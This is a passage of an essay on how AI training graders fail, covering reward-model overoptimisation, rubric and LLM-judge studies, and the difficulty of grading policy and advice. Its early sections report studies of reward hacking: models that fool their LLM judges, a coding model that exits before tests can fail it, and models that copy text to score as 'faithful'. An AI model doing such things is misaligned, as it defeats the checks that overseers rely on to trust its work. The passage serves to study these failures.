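Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on those scores, then optimised answers to score well on the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

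In the simplest version of the experiment, a program drew n answers to each prompt and kept the one that the small model scored highest. The improvement in true score then followed a simple curve:

true improvement = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the original model would usually write (it is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence). The constant α reflects how useful the small model is at first, and β reflects how quickly its scores become misleading. With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the improvement peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 answers. Keeping the best of about 22,000 raises d to 3 and reduces the improvement to 0.75. With reinforcement learning, the curve had a slightly different shape but also rose and then fell. Larger reward models and more training data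 raised the peak. Many laboratories add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but this did not improve the true score at the same distance.

Rubrics have the same weakness. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science rrubrics, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions. On difficult medical questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points within 600 steps.

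Yang and colleagues blame rubrics that reward the same things at every step. A model that learns to open each answer with a tidy bulleted summary can satisfy "well-organized" on every prompt, whatever the rest of the answer contains. To fix this, they drop a random 30–50% of the rubric items at each step. They score all the answers to one prompt on the same remaining items, so the scores stay comparable. A second version drops items with similar meanings together. If three items all reward tidy layout, dropping each independently half the time removes all three in only one step in eight, while dropping them as a block half the time removes all three in half of the steps.

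Scale Labs describes dropout as a one-line fix that mitigates the problem, and in the science experiment it did help, but only partly. Dropping about half of the items reduced the decline late in training from 21.5 points to 16.4. Performance peaked at 67.5% without dropout and 69.8% with it, so stopping the ordinary training at its peak would have gained nearly as much. But identifying that peak here required the stronger judge.

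A better training judge would solve only part of the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two kinds of failure. In the first, the training judge credits an answer with meeting a rubric item when stronger judges say it doesn't. In the second, the answer meets the rubric items but is still worse, as "The Visit" was. Even strong judges using a rubric favoured some answers that judges without a rubric rated worse overall.

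Both studies used other language models to estimate true quality. Yang and colleagues argue that this is enough to detect hacking, because a judge with a fixed bias would always score too high or always too low, which can't make one curve turn downwards while the other keeps rising. That argument is reasonable when the curve falls, but if it keeps rising, the model might still have learned to fool both judges.

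### When the stand-in for truth is fooled too

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Meta and Yale University that trained models to please their graders. The team used scores from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in place of true scores. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the team trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce those scores. Some judges gave a score immediately. Others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do from gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning. The team then trained three small language models for up to 1,200 steps, using these judges' scores as the reward, and gpt-oss-120b graded their answers to 1,000 new prompts.

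Training with judges that didn't reason produced the pattern that Gao and his co-authors had found. Most of the trained models eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Neither a larger judge nor a penalty for moving away from the original model prevented the fall, though the larger judge delayed it.

With the reasoning judges, the scores gpt-oss-120b gave rose throughout training, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But when the researchers inspected 100 outputs from the most successful model, built from Llama 3.1, they found that it consistently got high scores by misleading the judge. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target the trick didn't help.

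The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. The test used Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 comparing each answer to one from a baseline model. In creative writing, the Llama-based model, which has 8 billion parameters, beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time. It also ranked above the much larger Gemini 2.5, so from the ranking alone it would have seemed to be one of the best creative writers available.

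Only one of the three trained models reached 90%, and the stand-in's scores rose in this way only when the judges had learned from its written reasoning. The judges were models from 2025, and newer ones may resist this particular trick. The more general finding is that a judge's accuracy on existing answers was a poor predictor of its value in training. The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b, where 1 is perfect, and the score that gpt-oss-120b gave to the models trained with that judge.

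| Judge | Agreement on existing answers | Stand-in's final score for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | low |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from the stand-in | 0.893 | high |
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 0.878 | low |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by trial and error | 0.860 | low |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned from the stand-in | 0.859 | high |

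The model trained on the most accurate judge gamed it in the ordinary way, while the least accurate judge produced the model that reached 90%. A laboratory that chose its grader by accuracy on a fixed test set would have learned almost nothing about the effects of training on it. The judges that had learned the stand-in's reasoning seem to have copied its standard closely enough to share its blind spot, so a model that learned to fool them could also fool the stand-in.

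### Graders built for writing, and who checked them

Several teams that train models to write have used human readers to check results like these, though mostly on a small scale. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a grader at the Chinese company Alibaba that compares two pieces of writing. It first writes down which principles matter for that pair, then criticises both pieces and scores each from 0 to 10. During training, the program picks one of the model's own answers at random as a reference. Each of the other answers earns +1 if the grader scores it above the reference and −1 if not. Because the reference comes from the current model, the standard rises as the model improves.

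For comparison, the team trained the same base model with an ordinary reward model. Some of its responses soon degenerated into gibberish, yet it scored 8.87 out of 10 on the public benchmark WritingBench, the highest score in the comparison. The model trained with the critic scored 8.29. The model trained with the ordinary reward model also learned to praise and explain its own work, and this commentary took up about 22% of its average response, compared with 4.5% for the critic-trained model. Again, the grader that produced the worse writer had done better on existing pairs, matching human preferences on creative and cultural writing 64.7% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the critic. But Jia and colleagues changed the training procedure along with the grader, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the critic.

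Human readers evaluated Writing-R1, a related model that the team had trained with the same critic from a better starting point. On 166 prompts, they preferred Writing-R1 47 times and its starting point 13 times, with 106 ties. Against a version trained with the ordinary reward model, Writing-R1 won 28 times and lost 18, with 120 ties, a margin that could easily be chance. This is fair evidence that training with the critic improved the writing, but not that it worked better than the usual method.

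*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), also from Alibaba, has stronger human evidence. Its grader compares two continuations of a story by writing an analysis of qualities such as coherence, originality and emotional engagement, then picks one. On 500 pairs labelled by professional screenwriters, it agreed with them 68.3% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 60.0% of the time and an ordinary reward model 54.1%, which is close to the results for untrained graders on WritingPreferenceBench.

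The team then trained a story model with 72 billion parameters on this grader's verdicts. On 300 new prompts, human annotators preferred its stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59.1% of comparisons, preferred Gemini's in 25.4%, and rated the rest as ties. They also preferred its stories 62.7% of the time to those of a model trained by the same procedure on the ordinary reward model, so the choice of grader made a difference in this case. Training had apparently not yet reached the point where the grader's errors outweighed its useful feedback.

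It is less clear whose taste the grader had learned. The main text says that screenwriters labelled more than 4,000 training pairs and that the team added pairs on which several language models agreed. An appendix says the training preferences came mainly from language models. If the appendix is right, the grader's 68.3% agreement with screenwriters is more impressive, but training may also have passed on tastes that the models share and the screenwriters don't.

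These graders all stayed fixed while the writer trained against them. Facebook Research's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* proposes training a reasoning judge on the writer's current answers. This addresses the problem of unfamiliar text, because the judge is trained on each new habit soon after it appears. The judge still needs correct verdicts on those answers to learn from. If a language model supplies them, the judge may miss the same flaws that model misses, as the judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment seem to have done.

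### Judges that prefer AI prose

A grader can mislead a model even if the model hasn't learned to exploit it, because the grader may already prefer the way the model writes. Researchers at Meta removed sections such as the introduction or conclusion from published computer-science papers and had a language model write replacements of similar length. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that language-model judges preferred the replacements to the originals in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When GPT-5.6 first wrote a rubric for the task, the AI version won every time. The researchers found that these rubrics tended to reward breadth and penalise the human authors' deliberate omissions.

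Their remedy uses the expert's text as the standard. They revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the rubrics score the expert passages above the AI ones. They then train a model on those rubrics, look for weaknesses in the improved model, and repeat the process. *Aligning Autoresearch*, a later Meta paper by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), presents this as a way to make research agents communicate better with the people they work with. In a preliminary test on 13 papers, seven rounds of revision turned a 4.2-point lead for the AI sections into a 2.76-point lead for the human ones, measured on papers that hadn't guided the revisions.

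The trained model's score for paper sections then reached 9.60, on a scale where the human originals score 10. Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced that they had solved the problem of AI slop. Only 38 human judgments support this claim. The researchers read sections written for their own papers and preferred the trained model to its untrained version 16 times out of 18. Readers of stories preferred it 19 times out of 20. Margins that wide are unlikely to be due to chance, but the readers were comparing two versions of one model, so their choices don't show that it writes nearly as well as the experts. On Wikipedia articles, the same method raised the score only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9 without it.

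The remedy also assumes that the expert's version is better, which may be fair for most published papers but isn't true of all expert writing. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews of academic articles with reviews by well-paid human experts and reported that the AI reviews were better by every measure they could construct. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, former journal editors and an AI judge both preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. Revising a rubric until the human reviews won would have made that judge less accurate. A preference for AI prose is therefore an error only where suitable readers don't share it, and finding out requires asking them.

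### Is this peculiar to subjective work?

Defenders of subjective grading can reply that models game verifiable rewards too. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a model being trained on programming tasks learned to make its program exit before the tests could fail it. Scale Labs presents the second version of its coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as harder to game than the first. In Scale Labs' study of AI agents on real patient cases, up to one in five correct verdicts rested on an investigation that the case writers had explicitly prohibited. Programming has a standard of correctness even though models game its tests, so reward hacking in fiction can't show by itself that fiction has none.

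The reply is right about that, but the difference lies in how people discover the gaming and repair the grader. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and the only test is whether the program turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. The model could pass with a program that always prints "1, 2, 3". Testing a second list exposes the trick, and a computer can generate a million more lists and check the results without asking anyone's opinion. This works because sorting is defined independently of any particular test.

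An answer key can reveal a judge's flaws in the same way. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models to answer questions from documents, using easily computed measures of the qualities that certain LLM judges look for. The models learned to copy long passages from the documents, which such a judge would rate as highly faithful. A penalty for bad formatting, a common safeguard, made the copying worse. On medical questions with known answers, the models' accuracy averaged 0.21, down from 0.51 before training. Without those known answers, Nagori would have had to persuade readers that answers that looked faithful were useless.

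Even technical work often mixes mechanical checks with judgment. People have to decide what a program is for before anyone can test it, and a test may leave out something they care about. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, an AI agent designed benchmarks for other agents, and could have made them look difficult by setting impossible tasks. To prevent this, a program ran the agent's own reference solution and rejected any benchmark where that solution scored below 0.9. But in one benchmark, evidence files that were supposed to be neutral gave away the answers, and it took an LLM judge reading the files to catch that.

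With prose, though, there is only judgment. If one judge overrates a story, the evidence against its verdict has to come from other judges. More judges help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge's error has a variance of 1 and any two judges' errors have a correlation of c. Then the average of k judges has an error variance of:

c + (1 − c) / k

If the judges' errors are independent, c is 0 and a panel of ten reduces the variance from 1 to 0.1. If c is 0.5, the same panel reduces it only to 0.55, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.5. Language models learn from similar texts and often from one another, so their errors may well be correlated. Training can raise the correlation by rewarding answers that mislead all the judges. For example, a trick that a model learned by fooling one company's judge also fooled GPT-4.1, which is made by a different company.

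Human readers are useful here mainly because they make different mistakes from the grader. Anyone can recognise gibberish, and Liu and colleagues had to read only 100 outputs to see what their model was doing. Crude gaming of prose is therefore about as easy to expose as a program that prints the same three numbers, provided that somebody looks. Subtler gaming, such as giving every story the same kind of surprise ending or adding a little more flattery to career advice, might please readers who see only one answer.

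Detecting a small decline takes many more readings. It takes about 400 blind comparisons between an earlier and a later version of a model to reduce the margin of error to five percentage points. That is a modest expense for short stories, but for full-length novels it means 800 readings, or more than 5,000 hours of work. The laboratory would have to repeat the comparisons whenever further training might have changed how the model writes.

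## Grading public policy: forecasts and value judgments

Events can expose some mistakes in grading public policy, whereas only other readers can show that a grader overrated a story. Suppose a coastal town is considering a sea wall that costs $100 million, and a grader gives the plan 8 out of 10. That grade combines a forecast of what the wall will cause, compared with what would happen without it, and a value judgment about how good those effects are. If the wall crumbles in its first storm, the forecast was wrong. But events can't settle value judgments, such as how much the town should spend now to protect people who haven't been born yet.

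### Why outcomes are hard to read

Even the forecast is hard to check, because it is about the difference between what happens with the wall and what happens without it, and the town will see only one of these. If the town builds the wall and stays dry for ten years, the wall may have kept the water out, or there may have been no serious storm.

Researchers try to fill in the missing history with a comparison. In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania left its own unchanged. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed about 400 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the change. Average employment rose by 0.59 full-time jobs per restaurant in New Jersey and fell by 2.16 in Pennsylvania. If New Jersey would otherwise have followed Pennsylvania, the effect of the higher wage was:

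0.59 − (−2.16) = 2.75 jobs per restaurant

David Neumark and William Wascher later used payroll records from restaurants in the same two states and concluded that the higher wage had reduced employment. Economists were still arguing about the policy's effects years after it came into force. Anyone training a grader on such outcomes has to settle those arguments first.

A randomised trial gives a better comparison because it assigns the policy to towns or families at random. But a government can't assign half the country to a different central bank, and a job scheme that helps 500 people in a trial may be less effective when 500,000 people compete for the same vacancies.

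Time is another obstacle, because a laboratory can't wait a century to find out whether it should have rewarded a sea wall. Grades can also change the outcomes they predict. If a respected grader forecasts that a tax will cause a recession, firms may cut investment and bring one on, or parliament may drop the tax and leave the forecast untested. A government that adopted only the policies its grader approved would never learn how the rejected ones would have turned out.

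### Training on forecasts that events have settled

Some forecasts do come with something like an answer key. Events will settle by a known date whether a bill passes by June, and a program can then mark everyone who gave a probability. The usual mark is the Brier score, for which lower is better:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true chance of the event is q, the expected score is:

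q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is lowest when p equals q, so a forecaster does best by reporting the probability they believe. Scoring the forecast does not require anyone to judge the reasoning behind it.

Benjamin Turtel and colleagues used this score as a reward in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). They trained a model with 14 billion parameters on about 110,000 questions, some from the betting site Polymarket and the rest machine-written. The average of seven of its forecasts per question scored 0.193 on new questions. This was about as accurate as OpenAI's o1, a leading model of late 2024, and the probabilities matched the actual frequencies better. One version of the training didn't divide by the standard deviation, so that a wildly wrong forecast kept its full penalty. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025),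 Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel and colleagues later had a model write forecasting questions from news articles, which makes the supply nearly unlimited.

Most of these questions are about what will happen, but a policymaker needs to know what a policy would change. A model could correctly predict 5% unemployment next year without being able to predict whether a training scheme would lower it. The results of randomised trials are a better standard for grading predictions about a policy's effects.

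*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar et al., 2024) tested GPT-4 in this way. The model's predictions of 476 effects from 70 American survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects, and at 0.90 for studies that were unpublished when it was trained. That is impressive, but survey experiments typically measure what people say a few minutes after reading a message. GPT-4 was less accurate on field experiments and tended to overstate the size of effects, though newer models may do better.

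People aren't very good at predicting which policies will work. When Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 54 programmes meant to get 61,000 gym members to exercise more, outside judges failed to predict which would work best. Published research can also mislead forecasters. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos found that "nudges", such as reworded letters, changed behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, but by only 1.4 points in 126 trials that two nudge units ran for American government agencies. They attribute much of the gap to selective publication of striking results. A model that learned about policy mainly from journals would probably overestimate how well policies work.

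### One forecast, two verdicts

Suppose forecasting were perfect, and everyone knew that the sea wall would prevent exactly $1 billion of damage 100 years from now, after inflation, and do nothing else. The town would still have to decide how much that is worth today. Economists convert future amounts into present ones with a discount rate, r:

present value = future value / (1 + r)^years

At a 1.4% discount rate, the $1 billion is worth about $249 million today, so a wall costing $100 million passes easily. At 4.5%, the $1 billion is worth about $12 million, and the wall fails badly.

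These two rates represent the sides of a dispute between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus. The Stern Review, which the British government published in 2006, called for large and immediate cuts in carbon emissions. Nordhaus replied that its urgency came mostly from its low discount rate, and recommended cuts that started small and grew. Both men used a formula associated with the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

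r = δ + η × g

The growth rate g is how fast people get richer, and η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as they do. δ (delta) is the discount for lateness alone, which would apply even if future people were no richer than we are. Stern set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and g at 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus set δ at 1.5% and η at 2. His rates varied over time, but growth of 1.5% would give a discount rate of 4.5%.

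Only g is purely a forecast. Stern thought it wrong to care less about people because they are born later, so his δ of 0.1% allows only for the chance that humanity won't survive to enjoy the benefits. Nordhaus wanted δ and η to fit the returns that people actually accept when they save and invest. Those returns are facts, but it is an ethical question whether savers' impatience about their own money should decide how much a flood in 2126 matters. The remaining term, η, is partly factual, because psychologists might find out how much less a rich person gains from $100 than a poor one, but it also expresses how much inequality a society should tolerate.

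If the two rates are equally likely to be right, the expected present value is the average of $249 million and $12 million, or about $131 million, and the wall passes the cost-benefit test. That average is equivalent to a single rate of about 2.1%, which is closer to the low rate than the high one because the high rate adds almost nothing to the sum. Some governments lower the rate for distant effects for this reason. Averaging makes sense if people are unsure what future interest rates will be, but it is harder to defend when Stern and Nordhaus know all the same facts and disagree about what we owe to later generations.

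### Cost–benefit analysis as an official grader

Governments were using cost–benefit analysis to grade policies long before language models existed. Analysts list a policy's effects, put a dollar value on each and subtract the costs from the benefits. They normally value a benefit at what its recipients would be willing to pay for it. A policy passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

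Analysts value safety in the same way. Suppose each of 10,000 residents would pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which economists call the value of a statistical life. American agencies use somewhat higher figures. The value of a statistical life isn't the price of any particular person's life, and most people would spend far more to rescue a specific child trapped in a well.

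Willingness to pay depends on ability to pay, so poorer residents would offer less for the same reduction in risk. Applying the measure strictly would justify spending less to protect them. Agencies generally avoid this by using one figure for everyone, which is a decent choice but doesn't follow from the residents' own answers.

Distributional weights extend the idea to all costs and benefits. One formula multiplies each person's gains and losses by:

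weight = (median income / person's income)^1.4

Someone with half the median income gets a weight of about 2.64, and someone with twice the median gets about 0.38. Suppose a rule gives the first person $100 and costs the second $200. Without weights, it fails, with a net loss of $100. With weights, the gain counts as $264 and the loss as $76, so it passes with a net gain of $188.

The think tank Equitable Growth (2023) supported weights of this kind. It also complained that an analysis of a 2019 proposal to restrict food assistance counted billions of dollars in lost benefits only as a "transfer" from recipients to the government, which kept the loss out of the main comparison. Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center go further. In a passage quoted by Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, they argue that standard cost–benefit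 analysis gives little useful guidance on many tax and benefit rules because it ignores the redistribution those rules are meant to achieve.

In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, the economist Joseph Cordes (2026) objects to putting weights into the total, arguing that a single weighted figure mixes up whether a rule is efficient with whether it is fair. He would show the unweighted result and a separate account of who gains and who loses, and leave the weighing to politicians. This is good advice for a report to human readers, but a training program needs one number. An unweighted number wouldn't be neutral, because it would count a dollar as equally important to a cleaner and a millionaire.

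### The standard changed twice

Circular A-4 sets out how American agencies should do these analyses. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, first issued it in 2003, with discount rates of 3%, roughly what savers earn, and 7%, roughly what private investment earns. Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that in November 2023 OMB replaced both with a default of 2%, up from the 1.7% in its draft, and kept a recommendation on distributional weighting. OMB's regulatory office, OIRA, also set lower rates for the distant future, falling to 1.1%, because future interest rates are uncertain.

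Part of this revision was factual. Bergeson and Hutton report that the new default came from applying almost the same method as in 2003 to more recent numbers. Cordes thought those numbers came from unusual years, when the central bank was holding interest rates down, and suggested a default of about 3%. Evidence about interest rates bears much more directly on that disagreement than on whether to weight a poor person's dollar more heavily.

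The second change needed no new evidence. In January 2025 an executive order (White House, 2025) instructed OMB to replace the 2023 circular with the 2003 version. In April OMB's director restored the 1992 version of a companion circular on federal spending (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). Agencies must again use discount rates of both 3% and 7%, according to OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*. Critics cited in EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* say the law required a peer review before the switch.

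If a federal agency had proposed the sea wall as a rule, the $1 billion of prevented damage would have been worth at least $138 million under the 2023 circular, and the wall would have passed. In 2025 the same damage was worth $52 million at 3% and about $1.2 million at 7%, so the wall would have failed at both rates, though the 2003 circular does let agencies add a calculation at a lower rate when the effects reach later generations. A grader trained to reproduce official analyses from 2024 would have been wrong by the official standard a year later, even though neither the wall nor the flood forecast had changed.

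In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided to stop putting a dollar value on the harm to health that a rule avoids while it looked for better methods. It would still estimate how much pollution the rule prevents. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency said the old dollar figures suggested more certainty than it had. A spokeswoman, quoted in Mondaq's *There's No Such Thing As "Cost" Analysis Or "Benefit" Analysis*, said that not monetizing an effect isn't the same as not valuing it. That may be true of an official who reads the whole analysis, but an effect without a dollar value adds nothing to the total when benefits are summed.

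### What agreement among experts shows

Perhaps a grader could learn from experts instead of from a formula. One difficulty is that experts can agree that a document is good and still disagree about what it should recommend. Reviewers of the 2023 draft, for example, disagreed about the discount rate. OMB (2023) quotes the economist Kip Viscusi calling the draft "very well done" overall, but he also asked for a higher rate and no distributional weights. In the comments that Blomquist (2024) collected, Joseph Aldy found a lower rate reasonable, while Cary Coglianese warned that a single rate would give a false sense of precision.

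*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) found that experts in law teaching agreed more than one might expect. The researchers recruited 16 American professors of contract law, who wrote questions of the kind students bring to office hours, and selected 40 of the questions. Each professor answered ten, spending about three minutes on each, and two AI systems from Google answered all 40 at similar length. The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons, choosing the answer they would rather give a student. When comparing an AI answer with a professor's, they chose the AI answer about 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1% of the professors' answers.

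Many of the 40 questions have settled answers. One is whether a counteroffer ends the original offer, which it normally does. Ten others are about policy, such as why contract law disfavours punitive damages or why parties may fix their own damages in advance. The AI systems won by similar margins on every type of question. The judges agreed with one another most often on the policy questions, about 77% of the time, compared with 68% on questions about particular cases and statutes and 65% each on general doctrine and hypothetical cases.

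Salinas and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared professional standard. They compare the agreement rates with a minimum calculated from how often the AI answer won, but their formula can never put the minimum above the observed rate. If four judges split two against two, two of the six possible pairings of judges agree, a rate of one third, while the formula gives a minimum of zero. Judges who tossed coins would pass this test. A fairer baseline supposes that every judge independently picks the AI answer 75% of the time:

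0.75² + 0.25² ≈ 0.63

Agreement of 65% is barely above this, so on doctrine and hypotheticals the judges may have shared little beyond a general preference for the AI answers. The 77% on policy is clearly higher, but it comes from only ten questions. In the same study, an LLM judge, Llama-4 Maverick, matched the majority of the professors about as often as the most typical professor did. A grader can apparently learn to apply the professors' standard, even though it is unclear exactly what that standard is.

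It seems to be a standard for explaining policy, though. None of the ten questions is about which rule a legislature should enact. Two professors who disagree about whether courts should award punitive damages for broken contracts can prefer the same clear account of why courts usually refuse. If the question were whether to change the rule, their preferences would depend partly on what they expect the change to do and partly on how much they care about freedom of contract or protection for the weaker party. The panel's verdict would then depend on who was on it. If nine of the sixteen experts put freedom of contract first, replacing two of them with colleagues who don't could reverse the verdict, even if all the experts involved had the law and the forecasts right.

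### Voting on values, betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson's paper *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013) proposes futarchy, a system of government that would separate value judgments from forecasts. Citizens elect representatives, who define a numerical measure of national welfare, which might combine income, health, leisure and the state of the environment. Betting markets then determine which policies would raise it.

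Suppose a country is considering a carbon tax and measures welfare on a scale from 0 to 100. In one market, traders buy and sell an asset that will pay $1 per point of welfare ten years from now if the country adopts the tax. In a second market, the same asset pays only if the country rejects the tax. If the first asset trades at $62 and the second at $60, the traders as a group expect the tax to add two points, so the tax becomes law. The second market then cancels its trades and returns everyone's money. Ten years later, officials measure welfare and pay the holders of the first asset.

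So traders who know something have a reason to bet on it, and those who are often wrong lose money and influence. Nobody has to grade their arguments. But the payment tests only the forecast for the policy the country adopted. The $60 estimate for the country without the tax is never tested, and the two-point difference that was the reason for the decision is never observed.

A related objection is that the prices may reflect the conditions under which a policy is adopted rather than the policy's effect. Suppose governments adopt carbon taxes only when the economy is strong. Welfare would then be high after adoption even if the tax did nothing, and informed traders would price the first asset accordingly. Hanson replies that the problem shrinks if the prices determine the decision and traders know whatever the decision-makers know. Governments could also decide a small share of cases by lottery,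 so that adoption in those cases carries no information about the economy. This should work for small regulations, but few voters would accept a lottery about whether to go to war.

Rich traders might try to get the policy they want by pushing up its price. Hanson answers that a manipulator who overpays creates a chance for profit, which attracts better-informed traders. In a 2006 experiment he ran with Ryan Oprea and David Porter, paid manipulators failed to make prices less accurate. But the experiment involved small sums, and a company that stood to gain or lose billions from one regulation could afford to lose many bets.

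Distant effects are harder still, since few people will tie up their savings in a bet that settles in 2126. A shorter bet would need an interim measure, such as the estimated condition of the coast in ten years, and someone has to decide how much weight to give it. The discount rate also belongs in the definition of welfare, so the legislature would have to settle the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus before any market opened. It would also have to combine many people's values into one measure, which Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting shows is difficult. Futarchy verifies forecasts of a measure but leaves the question of whether the measure is good to the vote.

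### Can facts and values be separated?

Both futarchy and Cordes's separate accounts assume that people can describe a policy's effects without evaluating them. Some philosophers doubt this. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams drew attention to what he called thick concepts, such as treachery, brutality and courage, which describe and evaluate at the same time, unlike thin ones such as "good". Someone who calls a prison regime cruel makes a claim about how it treats people, which could be false, and also condemns it.

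In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), Hilary Putnam uses the word "cruel" to argue against a sharp divide between facts and values. A historian may write that a king was exceptionally cruel and that his cruelty provoked rebellions. The sentence explains events, as factual statements do, but calling the king cruel also requires some sense of which suffering is excessive or undeserved. Putnam accepts that it is sometimes useful to distinguish facts from values, but he denies that every statement can be classified as purely one or the other.

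One reply, which goes back to R. M. Hare, is to separate the concept's description from its evaluation. "Cruel" might mean "causes severe suffering deliberately", plus an expression of disapproval. People could then bet on the descriptive part in a market. John McDowell objected that cruel acts may have nothing in common that can be described without the evaluation. A surgeon who operates without anaesthetic in an emergency deliberately causes severe suffering and isn't cruel. A guard who returns a prisoner's letters unopened may be cruel without causing any suffering that a doctor would call severe. An outsider who didn't understand why people object to cruelty would have trouble guessing which new cases they would call cruel. A neural network that learned the pattern would be learning it from people's evaluations.

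Under the usual international definition, people are unemployed if they have no job, are available for work and have recently looked for it. A clerk can apply this definition without having an opinion about idleness. But suppose a town has 95 people in work and 5 looking for it, so its unemployment rate is 5%. If two of the five lose hope and stop looking, the rate falls to 3 out of 98, or about 3.1%, although nobody has found a job. Whether that is an improvement depends on why people care about unemployment.

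Definitions of poverty differ even more. The United States set its official poverty line in the 1960s at three times the cost of a basic diet, and now raises it with prices. The European Union treats people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60% of their country's median. If every income doubled after adjusting for inflation, the American rate would fall sharply and the European one wouldn't change. Statisticians can calculate either rate correctly, but they can't show by calculation whether poverty means lacking necessities or falling too far behind one's neighbours.

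Forecasts of unemployment and poverty can still be verified under Putnam's argument. Once a legislature has chosen a definition of poverty, a forecast of next year's rate can be plainly wrong, and people who dislike the definition can still bet on the rate. But the choice of definition is a value judgment that should be settled by voting, along with the discount rate and the weights. Voters can at least see the options when the terms are "unemployment" and "poverty", but cruelty is harder to define in advance. A legislature that wants less cruel prisons could use prediction markets to forecast hours of solitary confinement, and the forecast might be accurate. A prison governor could then cut those hours to zero but start treating prisoners cruelly in ways the measure misses, such as returning their letters.

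## Grading advice: what counts as success in someone else's life

The person who asks for advice decides what would count as success, and she may change her mind after taking it. By contrast, voters can argue about what a public policy is for before anyone adopts it.

Suppose Nina is 22 and has just finished her degree. A law firm has offered her a job, and a music college has offered her a place to study jazz piano. She can't defer either offer, so she has to turn one down. She asks a chatbot, which recommends law because she has debts, few pianists earn a good living, and she can still play in the evenings.

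She is disappointed and clicks thumbs-down. After a year she works 60 hours a week, has hardly touched a piano and thinks the advice was terrible. After ten years she loves her job, seldom thinks about playing and tells her friends that the chatbot was right. A grader that used her verdict as its answer key would have scored the same advice as poor, terrible or excellent, depending on when she was asked.

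Advice succeeds if the person's life goes better than it would have gone without it. This is easy to confuse with things that are simpler to measure. Nina disliked the advice, but that only describes her reaction on one afternoon. She followed it, but she might have followed bad advice just as readily. She is happy at 32, but she might have been happier as a pianist, or might have chosen law without asking anyone.

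Advice can also be sound, meaning it makes good use of what the adviser knew or could have found out. A grader can check much of this when the advice is given. A rubric could require the chatbot to ask how much Nina owes and to quote lawyers' salaries correctly. But sound advice can fail through bad luck, as it would have if the firm had gone bankrupt in her second year. People find it hard to judge the soundness of a decision separately from its outcome. In a 1988 study by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, participants judged a surgeon's decision to operate. They rated it lower if the patient died, even though the odds beforehand were the same.

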